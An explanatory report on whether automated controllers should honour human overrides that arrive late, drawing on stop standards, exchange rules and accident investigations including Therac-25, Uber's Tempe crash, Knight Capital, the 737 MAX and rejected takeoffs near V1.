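In 2000, Nasdaq generally had to receive a complaint about a mistaken trade within 30 minutes of the trade, according to FINRA's *Notice to Members 00-10*. Under its current rule, the member must instead submit the complaint within 30 minutes (Nasdaq, 2022). For an electronic complaint, the difference between submission and receipt is probably seconds. If another exchange passed the order to Nasdaq, the current rule generally gives that exchange 30 minutes from when it received its own member's complaint,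 but no more than 60 minutes from the trade.

### What a controller can still do

Once an override is late, the controller's options depend on how far the action has gone.

| When the override arrives | Possible response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff but before the commit point | Cancel the action | Delete an order before an auction runs |
| During an action that can stop partway | Abort to a safe state | Brake the crane and hold the pallet |
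| During an action that cannot stop partway | Limit the damage | Prevent a second dose of radiation |
| After the action is complete | Reverse it or compensate for it | Cancel a mistaken trade |

The controller has to determine which row applies. If the crane has sent the command to open the hook but the hook has no sensor, the controller can't detect whether the pallet is still hanging from it. The crane might then lift an empty hook, or swing a pallet that is half released.

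Before the commit point, the controller can still cancel an action, and only a rule prevents it from doing so. Exchanges, for example, lock some orders shortly before an auction. A notice from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the SEC (2026), describes how Nasdaq stops traders from cancelling or changing one type of opening order from 9:25 a.m., five minutes before the auction runs at 9:30.

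### Stopping in an orderly sequence

Once the action has begun, the safest way to stop it may take several steps. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | How the machine stops | Allowed for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | Yes |
| 1 | The machine uses its power to stop under control, then the power goes off | Yes |
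| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | No |

A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, but a heavy part may keep turning for some time. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts to a halt. A category 1 stop can be faster because the motors can brake the machine before the power goes off. ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes a family of industrial robots in which the motors bring the arm to a stop and the power goes off after about a second. Category 0 is the better choice if the motor or its controls are causing the danger.

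Some parts may also need power throughout the stop. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which holds a piece of metal in place while a machine cuts it. If the chuck lost power while the machine was still spinning, the piece could fly off. The standard therefore allows the designer to set a shutdown sequence in advance and requires the machine to complete the stop without further help and without creating new hazards.

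ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without having to consider what will happen next. This suits someone who has only a second to act, because the designer has already worked out the safest sequence. After the stop, the machine must not restart until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset itself must not start it.

Railway signallers face the same choice between a fast stop and a gentle one. A signaller who learns of a danger can shorten a train's movement authority, its permission to run as far as a certain place. *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by the Signaller* (2026), a draft procedure from the EU rail research partnership Europe's Rail, lets the signaller move the end of that authority to any point between the train and the danger. If the point is too close to the train, the train may brake at full force. If the train passes the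 point, the system "trips" it, applying emergency brakes that nobody can release until the train has stopped.

A late override can therefore start an action that nobody can override. The procedure advises signallers to choose a place that avoids a trip and lets the train stand safely. A companion draft, Europe's Rail's *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026), covers several trains at once and helps the signaller separate those that need emergency braking from those that need only a shorter authority.

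### When the action cannot stop

A pulse of radiation is over before anyone can respond, so a late override can only limit what follows. In the first Tyler accident, the Therac-25 shut itself down after the overdose, but its screen displayed a minor fault and a delivered dose of only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt a shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

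The operator could have prevented the second dose if she had known about the first. In its first correction plan, AECL proposed that such faults suspend the treatment, which would force the operator to reset the machine before using the beam again. To make the automatic shutdown faster, AECL also changed the software to cut off the beam after one high reading instead of three in a row, which had taken 0.3 seconds. AECL added a circuit that could stop the beam without the software.

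### Undoing a completed action

Some actions can be reversed after they are complete. When a trader types the wrong price and another trader accepts it, the exchange can cancel the trade as "clearly erroneous". The time limits for this at Nasdaq are:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The member submits a complaint | 30 minutes after the trade |
| Nasdaq may accept a late complaint about an extreme price | 60 minutes after the trade |
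| Nasdaq notifies the other party | Generally 30 minutes after it receives the complaint |
| Nasdaq decides | Generally 30 minutes after it receives the complaint, and before regular trading starts the next day |

Outside regular hours, Nasdaq can normally cancel a mistaken trade only if the price differs from the last sale by at least 20 percent for shares worth up to $25, 10 percent for those up to $50, and 6 percent for those above $50. If a share last sold for $40 and someone buys it for $43 by mistake, the trade stands, but at $44 Nasdaq can cancel it. Above $52, the difference is more than three times the 10 percent threshold, so Nasdaq may accept a complaint up to an hour after the trade.

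These limits protect the other party, who may already have sold the shares or made other trades that depend on them. A fixed threshold also lets both sides predict whether a trade will stand. US exchanges reduced their discretion over these decisions after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices briefly collapsed. Nasdaq charges $250 for each unsuccessful complaint after the second in a month, to discourage weak ones.

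Since 2022, most trades during regular hours have not been open to review. Exchanges now use price bands to block trades too far from recent prices. Nasdaq argues in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2022) that these bands can protect investors better than cancelling trades afterwards, because they prevent mistaken trades from happening. Reviews remain possible in a few cases, such as when a technical fault lets a trade through outside the bands.

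The price bands, which are set by an agreement called the LULD Plan, do not cover trading outside regular hours, so cancellation matters more there. US exchanges expect to begin overnight trading on 6 December 2026, according to a letter about the plan. The SEC reports that Nasdaq's protections against clearly erroneous trades will not change when its night session starts.

If the exchange lets a mistaken trade stand, the trader can still sell the shares, perhaps at a loss. The sale compensates for the first trade but doesn't erase it. Knight Capital, a broker whose faulty software flooded the market with orders in 2012, had to handle most of its mistaken trades this way. Physical harm may be only partly repairable. After a Therac-25 gave a patient in Yakima, Washington, an overdose in December 1985, surgeons repaired the injury with skin grafts, but she still had scars and a minor disability.

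## What have accidents shown about overrides under time pressure?

People in accidents often have no reason to expect an alarm, unlike volunteers in response-time experiments. In five well-documented cases, people had from a few seconds to 45 minutes to intervene. Time was short in most of these cases, but missing information and ineffective controls contributed at least as much to the harm.

### A minute to identify an aircraft

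The Patriot is an American system that uses radar and ground-launched missiles to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft on their own side, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

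The battery crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly towards them. The computer had classified the aircraft, a Tornado, by its flight path and its failure to answer an electronic identity check. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent could meet them. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, with no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not run a second, unencrypted identity check because it did not have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the sky.

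The controls worked, and the crew could have held fire. The RAF's inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the target had really been a missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

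Trusting the system was riskier than it seemed, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged, all probably successfully, and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had recognised every missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 20,000 for a threat, it would have raised nine correct alarms and about two false ones. Nearly one alarm in five would have been false, even though the software classified 99.995 percent of friendly flights correctly. The real figures were nine missiles and two aircraft. The calculation is only an illustration, because one flight could pass many radars and the Board puts the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions.

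The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot shot down in April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Having three groups of people involved did not prevent the shootdown, perhaps because they relied on similar data.

The Board described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack but suited this war poorly. It called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The RAF's commander recommended that every aircraft check its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the transponder could fail. A working transponder would give the crew a reason to doubt the computer when it was wrong about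 a friendly aircraft, and more control would give them the chance to act on that doubt.

A similar gap in information contributed to the cruiser USS Gettysburg shooting down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the sailors on watch did not clearly understand which of their identification functions were working.

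### One second without braking

On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car had one operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official investigation report, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

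| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and suppressed braking for 1 second, without an alert |
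| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The software took so long to predict a collision because it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. It treated an unknown object without a history as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would travel along its lane. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

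Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the operator received no signal that the second had begun. If the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact, and Uber relied on the operator to do so.

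The operator's controls worked, and touching the brake, steering or accelerating would have disengaged the automation immediately. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. The operator looked up about a second before impact, too late to avoid the collision.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the suppression was only part of the problem. When the software predicted the collision, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. If it had done so immediately, the impact speed would have been:

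*√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or 18 mph*

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Without the one-second delay before braking, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph, because a second limit, meant to keep the ride smooth, prevented the software from increasing its braking quickly.

The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car didn't have to stop completely.

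About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. If she had responded that quickly to an alert when the software predicted the collision, she would still have been too late, but an alert when the radar first detected the pedestrian could have been early enough. However, an alarm that sounded for every object near the road would sound constantly.

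Uber changed both the software and the supervision. The software now keeps an object's history when its classification changes, allows for people crossing anywhere, and no longer suppresses braking, even when braking can only reduce the impact. Uber also quadrupled the rate at which braking can increase. It left Volvo's system on, returned to two operators per car and began monitoring their attention in real time. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact, far earlier than faster reflexes could have made the operator brake. However, Uber ran the simulation itself and knew exactly what the car would meet.

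### Forty-five minutes of faulty trading

Knight Capital, an American broker, had much longer to intervene when its trading software went wrong on 1 August 2012. Over about 45 minutes, a program that should have filled 212 customer orders made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to an update in the preceding days. A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market but missed the eighth. The new code reused a marker that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg split large orders into small ones and was supposed to stop when the large order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and had not retested the function,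 so the eighth server kept sending orders.

The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails named the faulty function but included no description of what it would do. Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them, so nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

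After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw an unusually large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing automatically stopped trading when the position exceeded it. Knight's main risk monitor sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind during heavy trading. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they had come from.

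Knight had no procedure for halting the program or deciding when to disconnect it from the market. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. Disconnecting the program would have stopped the losses even if no one understood their cause.

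Some strategies in another of Knight's trading groups already had a better safeguard, which shut them down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under its rule on controls for brokers with direct market access (SEC, 2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, trading limits and response to incidents.

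### Controls that worked against the pilots

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was landing at Nagoya when the first officer accidentally moved the lever for a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The crew decided to land anyway, and the two pilots and the autopilot gave the aircraft opposing commands. It crashed about 100 seconds after the first officer moved the lever, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

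The crew had engaged the autopilot while the aircraft was still in go-around mode. The first officer pushed the control column forward to descend, which moved the elevators at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole tailplane to raise the nose, and the harder the first officer pushed, the further the two commands diverged. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) explains that the computer treated the pilot's input as a disturbance to cancel out, much like a gust of wind.

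The pilots knew the aircraft was in go-around mode but did not use the correct procedure to cancel it. Japanese investigators found that the aircraft had no direct warning that its tailplane was so far out of position. When the crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, the tailplane stayed near its nose-up limit. Automatic stall protection then increased thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over and tried to climb away, but the aircraft pitched up steeply, lost speed and stalled.

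Pushing hard on the column would have disconnected the autopilot in some modes, but not in go-around mode. In 1993, Airbus had recommended a modification that would let a strong push disconnect the autopilot during a go-around above 400 feet, but China Airlines had not yet fitted it to this aircraft. Regulators made the modification mandatory after the crash.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a similar weakness. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically lowered the nose if a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors on each flight. Faulty sensor readings led to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

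On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down movement of the tailplane. Boeing disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when a pilot was pulling back. The pilots could move the tailplane back toward nose-up with electric switches on the column, but MCAS could begin again 5 seconds after they released the switches. A full activation moved the tailplane 2.5 degrees in about 9 seconds, so a pilot who reversed only 2 degrees each time would leave it another half a degree nose-down after each cycle. To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to turn off electric power to the tailplane with a pair of cutoff switches. They then had to adjust the tailplane with a hand wheel.

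In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about 4 seconds, in line with federal guidance. In 2020 the US House of Representatives' transportation committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's tests, like those at the Salem nuclear plant, also left out the hardest case. American accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the movement of the tailplane alone, without reproducing the sensor failure behind it, which would have set off several other alerts.

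On both flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. None of the warnings named MCAS. The Lion Air crew had never heard of it, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Their captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea about a minute later, 11 minutes after take-off.

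The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from the warnings that followed the first crash. They used the cutoff switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. Some investigators criticised the crew for leaving the engines at take-off power, which made the wheel harder to turn. Flight data indicate that the crew then restored the electric power and MCAS lowered the nose again. The flight lasted about 6 minutes.

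Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide. Boeing then changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once for each event, and limited it so that pilots could always overcome it by pulling on the column. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator.

Pilots could switch off the automation on both airliners, as they can with the F-16's Auto GCAS. The A300 had a disconnect button and the 737 MAX had cutoff switches, but neither control moved the tailplane back from where the automation had put it. The crews still had to rebalance the aircraft, with less height or more speed than when the problem began.

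### Whether more time would have helped

| Accident | Time available | What people knew | What they lacked most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | About 1 minute | A missile symbol was approaching and the identity check had failed | Information |
| Tempe | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive operator | Nothing from the system until 0.2 seconds before impact | Time, after the operator looked away |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes, plus almost 90 minutes of unread e-mails | Positions were growing for an unknown reason | Information and a procedure for stopping |
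| Nagoya | About 100 seconds | The aircraft was in go-around mode | An effective control |
| 737 MAX | 11 and 6 minutes in flight, but seconds to counter each activation | Several alerts, none of which named the cause | An effective control, and for Lion Air also information |

The categories in the last column overlap because people who lack information need time to find it. One way to separate them is to imagine that everyone had twice as much time and nothing else changed.

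In the Tornado case, another minute would probably have saved the aircraft if the crew had used it to wait. In Tempe, the software would have predicted the collision 2.4 seconds before impact instead of 1.2. With the one-second suppression, the alert would have sounded with 1.4 seconds left, less than half the time the operator had needed to respond to the earlier alert. At Knight, another 45 minutes without a way to halt the program would have increased the losses. The Nagoya and Lion Air pilots had found controls that seemed to work, at least partly, and more time would have helped only if they had then looked for others. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel, and more time at the same speed would not have made it easier.

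Extra time would therefore have clearly helped in only one case, while better information would have helped in all of them by reducing the time people needed. The Patriot crew would not have needed a minute if the Tornado had responded to the identity check. An automatic trading limit would have protected Knight even while its staff remained confused.

### When an override makes things worse

Knight's technicians did harm by intervening, and so did the operator of an Uber test vehicle in another incident that the NTSB describes. The operator took control to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one. That may have been the better outcome, since a head-on collision could have been far worse.

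On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude over southern Germany. Both had TCAS, an automated collision-avoidance system. An air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS advised them to climb. They kept descending despite the advisory, while the cargo aircraft also descended, as its own TCAS had advised. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS advisories, killing 71 people.

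The controller gave the instruction in good faith, and the Russian crew had a plausible reason to follow it because the controller appeared to have a full view of the situation. But the controller did not know what TCAS had advised. Inagaki says that doing the opposite of an advisory is especially dangerous because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their advice. An override that would be harmless if only one aircraft were involved can undo a plan that depends on both. After the accident, international rules made clear that pilots should follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

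This case limits the lesson of Nagoya and the 737 MAX. In those crashes, the automation was wrong and counteracted the pilots' attempts to correct it. Over Germany, the automation was right, but people could ignore it too easily. Neither the person nor the machine can safely have priority in every situation, so priority has to depend on which is likely to have better information at that moment.

### More recent cases

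Reports of recent incidents seldom include such precise timelines. In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. An analyst using AI had misidentified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and that the public account does not explain how they discovered it.

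People stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship, so the late correction succeeded. But without knowing how much time remained, nobody can say whether the safeguards worked with time to spare or the military was lucky. Keating sees the case as a likely example of automation bias, which is plausible but hard to confirm while it is unclear how the analyst used the AI.

The automated landing of a King Air in Colorado in December 2025 has a better timeline, but the crew left the system on, so the incident does not show how well they would have used their 19 minutes.

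### What accident records leave out

When people override an automated system in time, there is often no damage and no investigation, so accidents can't show how often overrides succeed. These five accidents were chosen because they are well documented, so they also can't show how common each kind of failure is.

Studying only accidents can make causes look stronger or weaker than they are. The operator in the Tempe crash spent 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. Even if looking down had no effect on safety, operators who did it that often would be looking down in about a third of their crashes. Investigators could show that distraction mattered because they worked out when she could have seen the pedestrian and how long the car needed to stop. A list of crashes with distracted operators would not be enough to show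 this without a record of how often distracted operators had no crash.

Uber had some of the data for such a comparison. Its operators marked each takeover on a tablet, with one button for potentially hazardous situations and another for the rest. By the time of the crash, its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Counting the hazardous takeovers that ended safely would give a better measure of the operators' reliability than looking at the one that came too late. Michalski and Drozdowski took this approach in their European study of TCAS advisories, counting a year's advisories whether or not anything went wrong.

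Some successful overrides become famous. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Such stories are a biased sample, because people rarely hear about cases where someone wrongly doubted the computer but did no harm.

Even thorough investigations can lack evidence. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot losses. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make the right choice look more obvious than it was at the time. The crew watching the Tornado's symbol, for example, took it for a missile that might kill them within a minute.

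People who successfully override a system can also record too little to help the next person. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, and after several minutes they used the cutoff switches, flew on to Jakarta and landed safely. Before the aircraft took off again the next morning, they reported instrument problems in the maintenance log, but not the shaking control column or their use of the switches that had stopped the nose from dropping.

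## Should a controller honour a good-faith override that comes too late?

If an operator presses the stop button a second after the cutoff, the controller can often still obey. Designers have to decide in advance whether it should, because nobody will have time to discuss it then. The question matters only while the controller can still change the action. A late override cannot undo a radiation pulse that has already ended, though it can prevent another.

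### Reasons to honour it

The simplest argument for honouring a late override is that a person's authority over the system does not end at the deadline. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) holds that people must be able to take full control of a system because they remain responsible for what it does, even while the automation is in control. An operator who presses stop a second late is as responsible for the plant as they were a second earlier. The programmer may have chosen the cutoff years ago, knowing nothing about today's faulty sensor.

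Defenders of the cutoff can reply that it is a human decision too. Its designers had time to calculate and consult, and they may have wanted to guard against hasty last-second decisions. A controller that enforces the cutoff is then following one human instruction instead of another. This reply is much less convincing if the designers didn't foresee the situation.

Many cutoffs also come well before the point of no return. A stock exchange that locks orders five minutes before an auction could still delete them during those five minutes. Airliners have a takeoff decision speed, V1, above which pilots should no longer abort. *500 Meters to Spare* (Lacagnina, 2011) describes a Boeing 737 whose first officer aborted above V1 because he believed the aircraft was unsafe to fly. The captain took over and stopped with 500 metres of a 3,000-metre runway left, and nobody was hurt. The Dutch Safety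 Board neither faulted nor condoned the decision, though it called such aborts improper and unsafe in principle. On a shorter runway, the same decision could have ended in a crash. The case therefore supports using the real margin where the controller can measure it, but it does not support ignoring the cutoff.

A late override can also give the controller new information. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) analyses a system that engages a target unless a person aborts. The person combines the machine's classification with information the machine lacks, so an abort is evidence that the classification may be wrong. The off-switch game, a model from AI research, uses a similar idea. A late abort might be better evidence than an early one if the person has looked for longer, or worse if they have panicked. Only records of past late overrides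 can show which is more common.

Finally, the system may have caused the delay. In the invented warehouse crane, up to 185 milliseconds can pass before the motion program processes a button press. It seems unfair to hold operators to a deadline they missed because of the system, so such a delay is a good reason to excuse them and to end the countdown earlier. It is a weaker reason to obey the command, because a half-open hook is equally dangerous whether the network or the operator was slow.

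### Reasons to refuse it

Changing course late can be worse than following either course from start to finish. Suppose that an invented aircraft reaches V1 at 80 metres per second, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 3, and that the runway is just long enough to stop from V1. If the pilot starts braking 2 seconds late, the aircraft has covered another 164 metres and is moving at 84 metres per second, so it also needs 109 metres more to stop. It runs off the end of the runway at:

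*√(2 × 3 × 273) ≈ 40 metres per second, or about 145 km/h*

If the pilot had braked at V1, the aircraft would have stopped on the runway, and if the pilot had not braked at all, it would have taken off. This objection to honouring a late override does not apply where switching does no harm, as when an exchange deletes an order that has not yet traded.

Other people may also rely on the commitment. In the 2002 collision over southern Germany, the cargo crew descended as their collision-avoidance system advised, which was safe only if the other aircraft climbed. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, points out that the system had no authority to make either crew comply. Supporters of late overrides can reply that the controller could warn everyone affected. A warning works for a warehouse crane, because people can stand clear while it stops,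 but two aircraft seconds apart have no time to agree on a new plan.

Accepting late commands also gives intruders and cheats another opportunity. Forgery is mainly a reason to authenticate commands, since a controller that can't detect a forged command after the cutoff probably couldn't detect one before it. Gaming is harder to prevent, because a trader trying to manipulate an auction has a valid login and would pass authentication. The objection is strongest where people can profit by waiting. A reactor operator has less to gain from waiting, although a manager who wants to save an expensive batch might pressure them to wait.

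A soft cutoff may also encourage people to delay. If operators learn that the controller accepts overrides for 30 seconds after the countdown ends, they may treat those 30 seconds as part of the window. Drivers in the takeover experiments responded more slowly when they had a longer time budget, though this evidence is indirect because they were not exploiting a grace period. Making acceptance depend on the circumstances would keep operators from counting on it. That is better than keeping the extra time secret, because people who use the machine every day would probably discover it.

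### The takeoff decision

V1, a speed reached during an aircraft's takeoff, is the best-studied cutoff of this kind. Inagaki, in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), explains that it is both the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still halt on the remaining runway, and the lowest speed from which the aircraft can continue with a failed engine and reach 35 feet by the end of the runway. Crews calculate it for each takeoff from factors such as the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. After V1 the aircraft is committed to taking off, so an attempt to abort is a late override.

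Pilots get little practice at this decision outside simulators. In *Rejecting a takeoff after V1…why does it (still) happen?*, a study from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, van Es (2010) estimates that crews abort about one takeoff in 1,800. A long-haul pilot might abort a takeoff once in 25 years. Almost 90 percent of these aborts happen below 100 knots, where stopping is easy. Inagaki's chapter gives a lower rate of one in 3,000 and adds that about one abort in 1,000 ends in an overrun. Pilots had begun to stop above V1 in 58 percent of those accidents and incidents.

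van Es collected 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which the crew began to abort after V1. In 90 percent of them, the aircraft could not stop on the runway. With hindsight, the decision to abort was wrong in 51 percent of the cases up to 1993 and 44 percent of the later ones. Most of the pilots had believed they were right, often in confusing situations such as an engine failure with heavy vibration.

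These figures exaggerate the danger of late aborts in general and cannot show how often late overrides are mistaken, because the sample excludes late aborts that ended without a serious incident. Some of the pilots may also have decided in time, before V1, but acted after it.

The usual rule has an exception. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, an aviation safety reference, explains that a pilot who finds that the aircraft cannot get airborne must abort, even if it will probably run off the runway. Van Es gives the failure of several engines as another reason to treat an aircraft as unsafe to fly. But pilots have little guidance on recognising such conditions and must judge them within seconds.

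Designers also try to prevent late aborts by delaying warnings. Inagaki notes that if an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or until about 25 seconds after V1. The pilots could do little about the fire before then, and they might be tempted to stop if they heard the bell.

### When the computer should decide

Inagaki's finding that a computer should handle some engine failure warnings near V1 rests on a model with five assumptions:

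1. The warning may be false.
2. A pilot needs time to recognise the warning, analyse the situation and act.
3. The pilot may misjudge the warning, taking a true one for false or a false one for true.
4. The pilot may be unable to judge it at all. A pilot with a "trustful" policy then assumes that the engine has failed, while one with a "distrustful" policy assumes that it is working.
5. A wrong or late decision has a cost, which depends on the situation.

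He then compared the expected loss after a warning for three decision-makers. In the table, *L(C)* is the loss if the computer decides, *L(T)* if a trustful pilot does, and *L(D)* if a distrustful pilot does.

| When the warning sounds | Order of expected losses | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | *L(D) < L(T) ≤ L(C)* | The pilot |
| Below V1 but near it | *L(D) < L(T)*; *L(C)* may be higher or lower | Depends on the situation |
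| Almost at V1, when only the computer can begin to stop in time | *L(D) < L(T)*; *L(C)* may be higher or lower | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when neither can begin to stop in time | *L(C) < L(D) < L(T)* | The computer |

Far below V1, the computer does worst, probably because a pilot has time to recognise a false warning and avoid an unnecessary stop. In the last row, continuing is always the right choice. The pilot does worse there because the engine failed before V1, which can make the pilot think there is still time to stop. The distrustful policy beats the trustful one in every row, and Inagaki equates it with "go-mindedness", a readiness to continue the takeoff when in doubt.

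In the last row, the computer's advantage is that it doesn't override too late. Inagaki gives it authority there to continue the takeoff but not to abort it, because no pilot would accept a computer that stopped the aircraft while the pilot was trying to fly. Inagaki published the formal proof in 2000 and concluded that the decision should be neither fully automatic nor always the pilot's.

The proof holds for a model that covers only engine failure warnings. In van Es's later cases, 82 percent of the aborts had other causes, such as burst tyres or incorrect flap settings. A computer that monitored only the engines would block every abort after V1, including one by a pilot whose aircraft could not leave the ground. Inagaki's result therefore justifies blocking a late override when the computer has the relevant information, but not when the pilot may know of a different danger.

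### "Go" and "Abort"

Better information might let the pilot keep the decision. A pilot should abort the takeoff if an engine fails before V1 and continue if it fails after, so an "engine failure" message leaves the pilot to work out which to do. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) found that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" was more effective than the conventional caution.

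In the model, a "Go" message lets the pilot do as well as the computer when neither could stop in time. The message does not remove the problem slightly earlier, when only the computer can begin to stop by V1. This fits the experiments, in which better displays alone did not work as well as shifting authority.

The advice can also go out of date while the pilot is reading it. Inagaki and colleagues call such advice "time-fragile", because an "Abort" that is correct half a second before V1 is wrong by the time the pilot has moved the throttles. They argued that this could damage pilots' trust in the automation and their self-confidence, and they tested a display that made the time limit visible. *The effect of an advisory system on pilots' go/no-go decision during take-off* reports promising simulator results for another approach, a prototype designed to improve pilots' own judgement of acceleration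 and deceleration.

### Final human authority

Inagaki's conclusion conflicts with a well-known principle of automation design, that the human operator must keep final authority over the automation. David Woods held this view in 1989, drawing on industries outside aviation, and Charles Billings developed it for aircraft at NASA in the 1990s. Under this principle, a controller could advise against a late override but would have to obey it.

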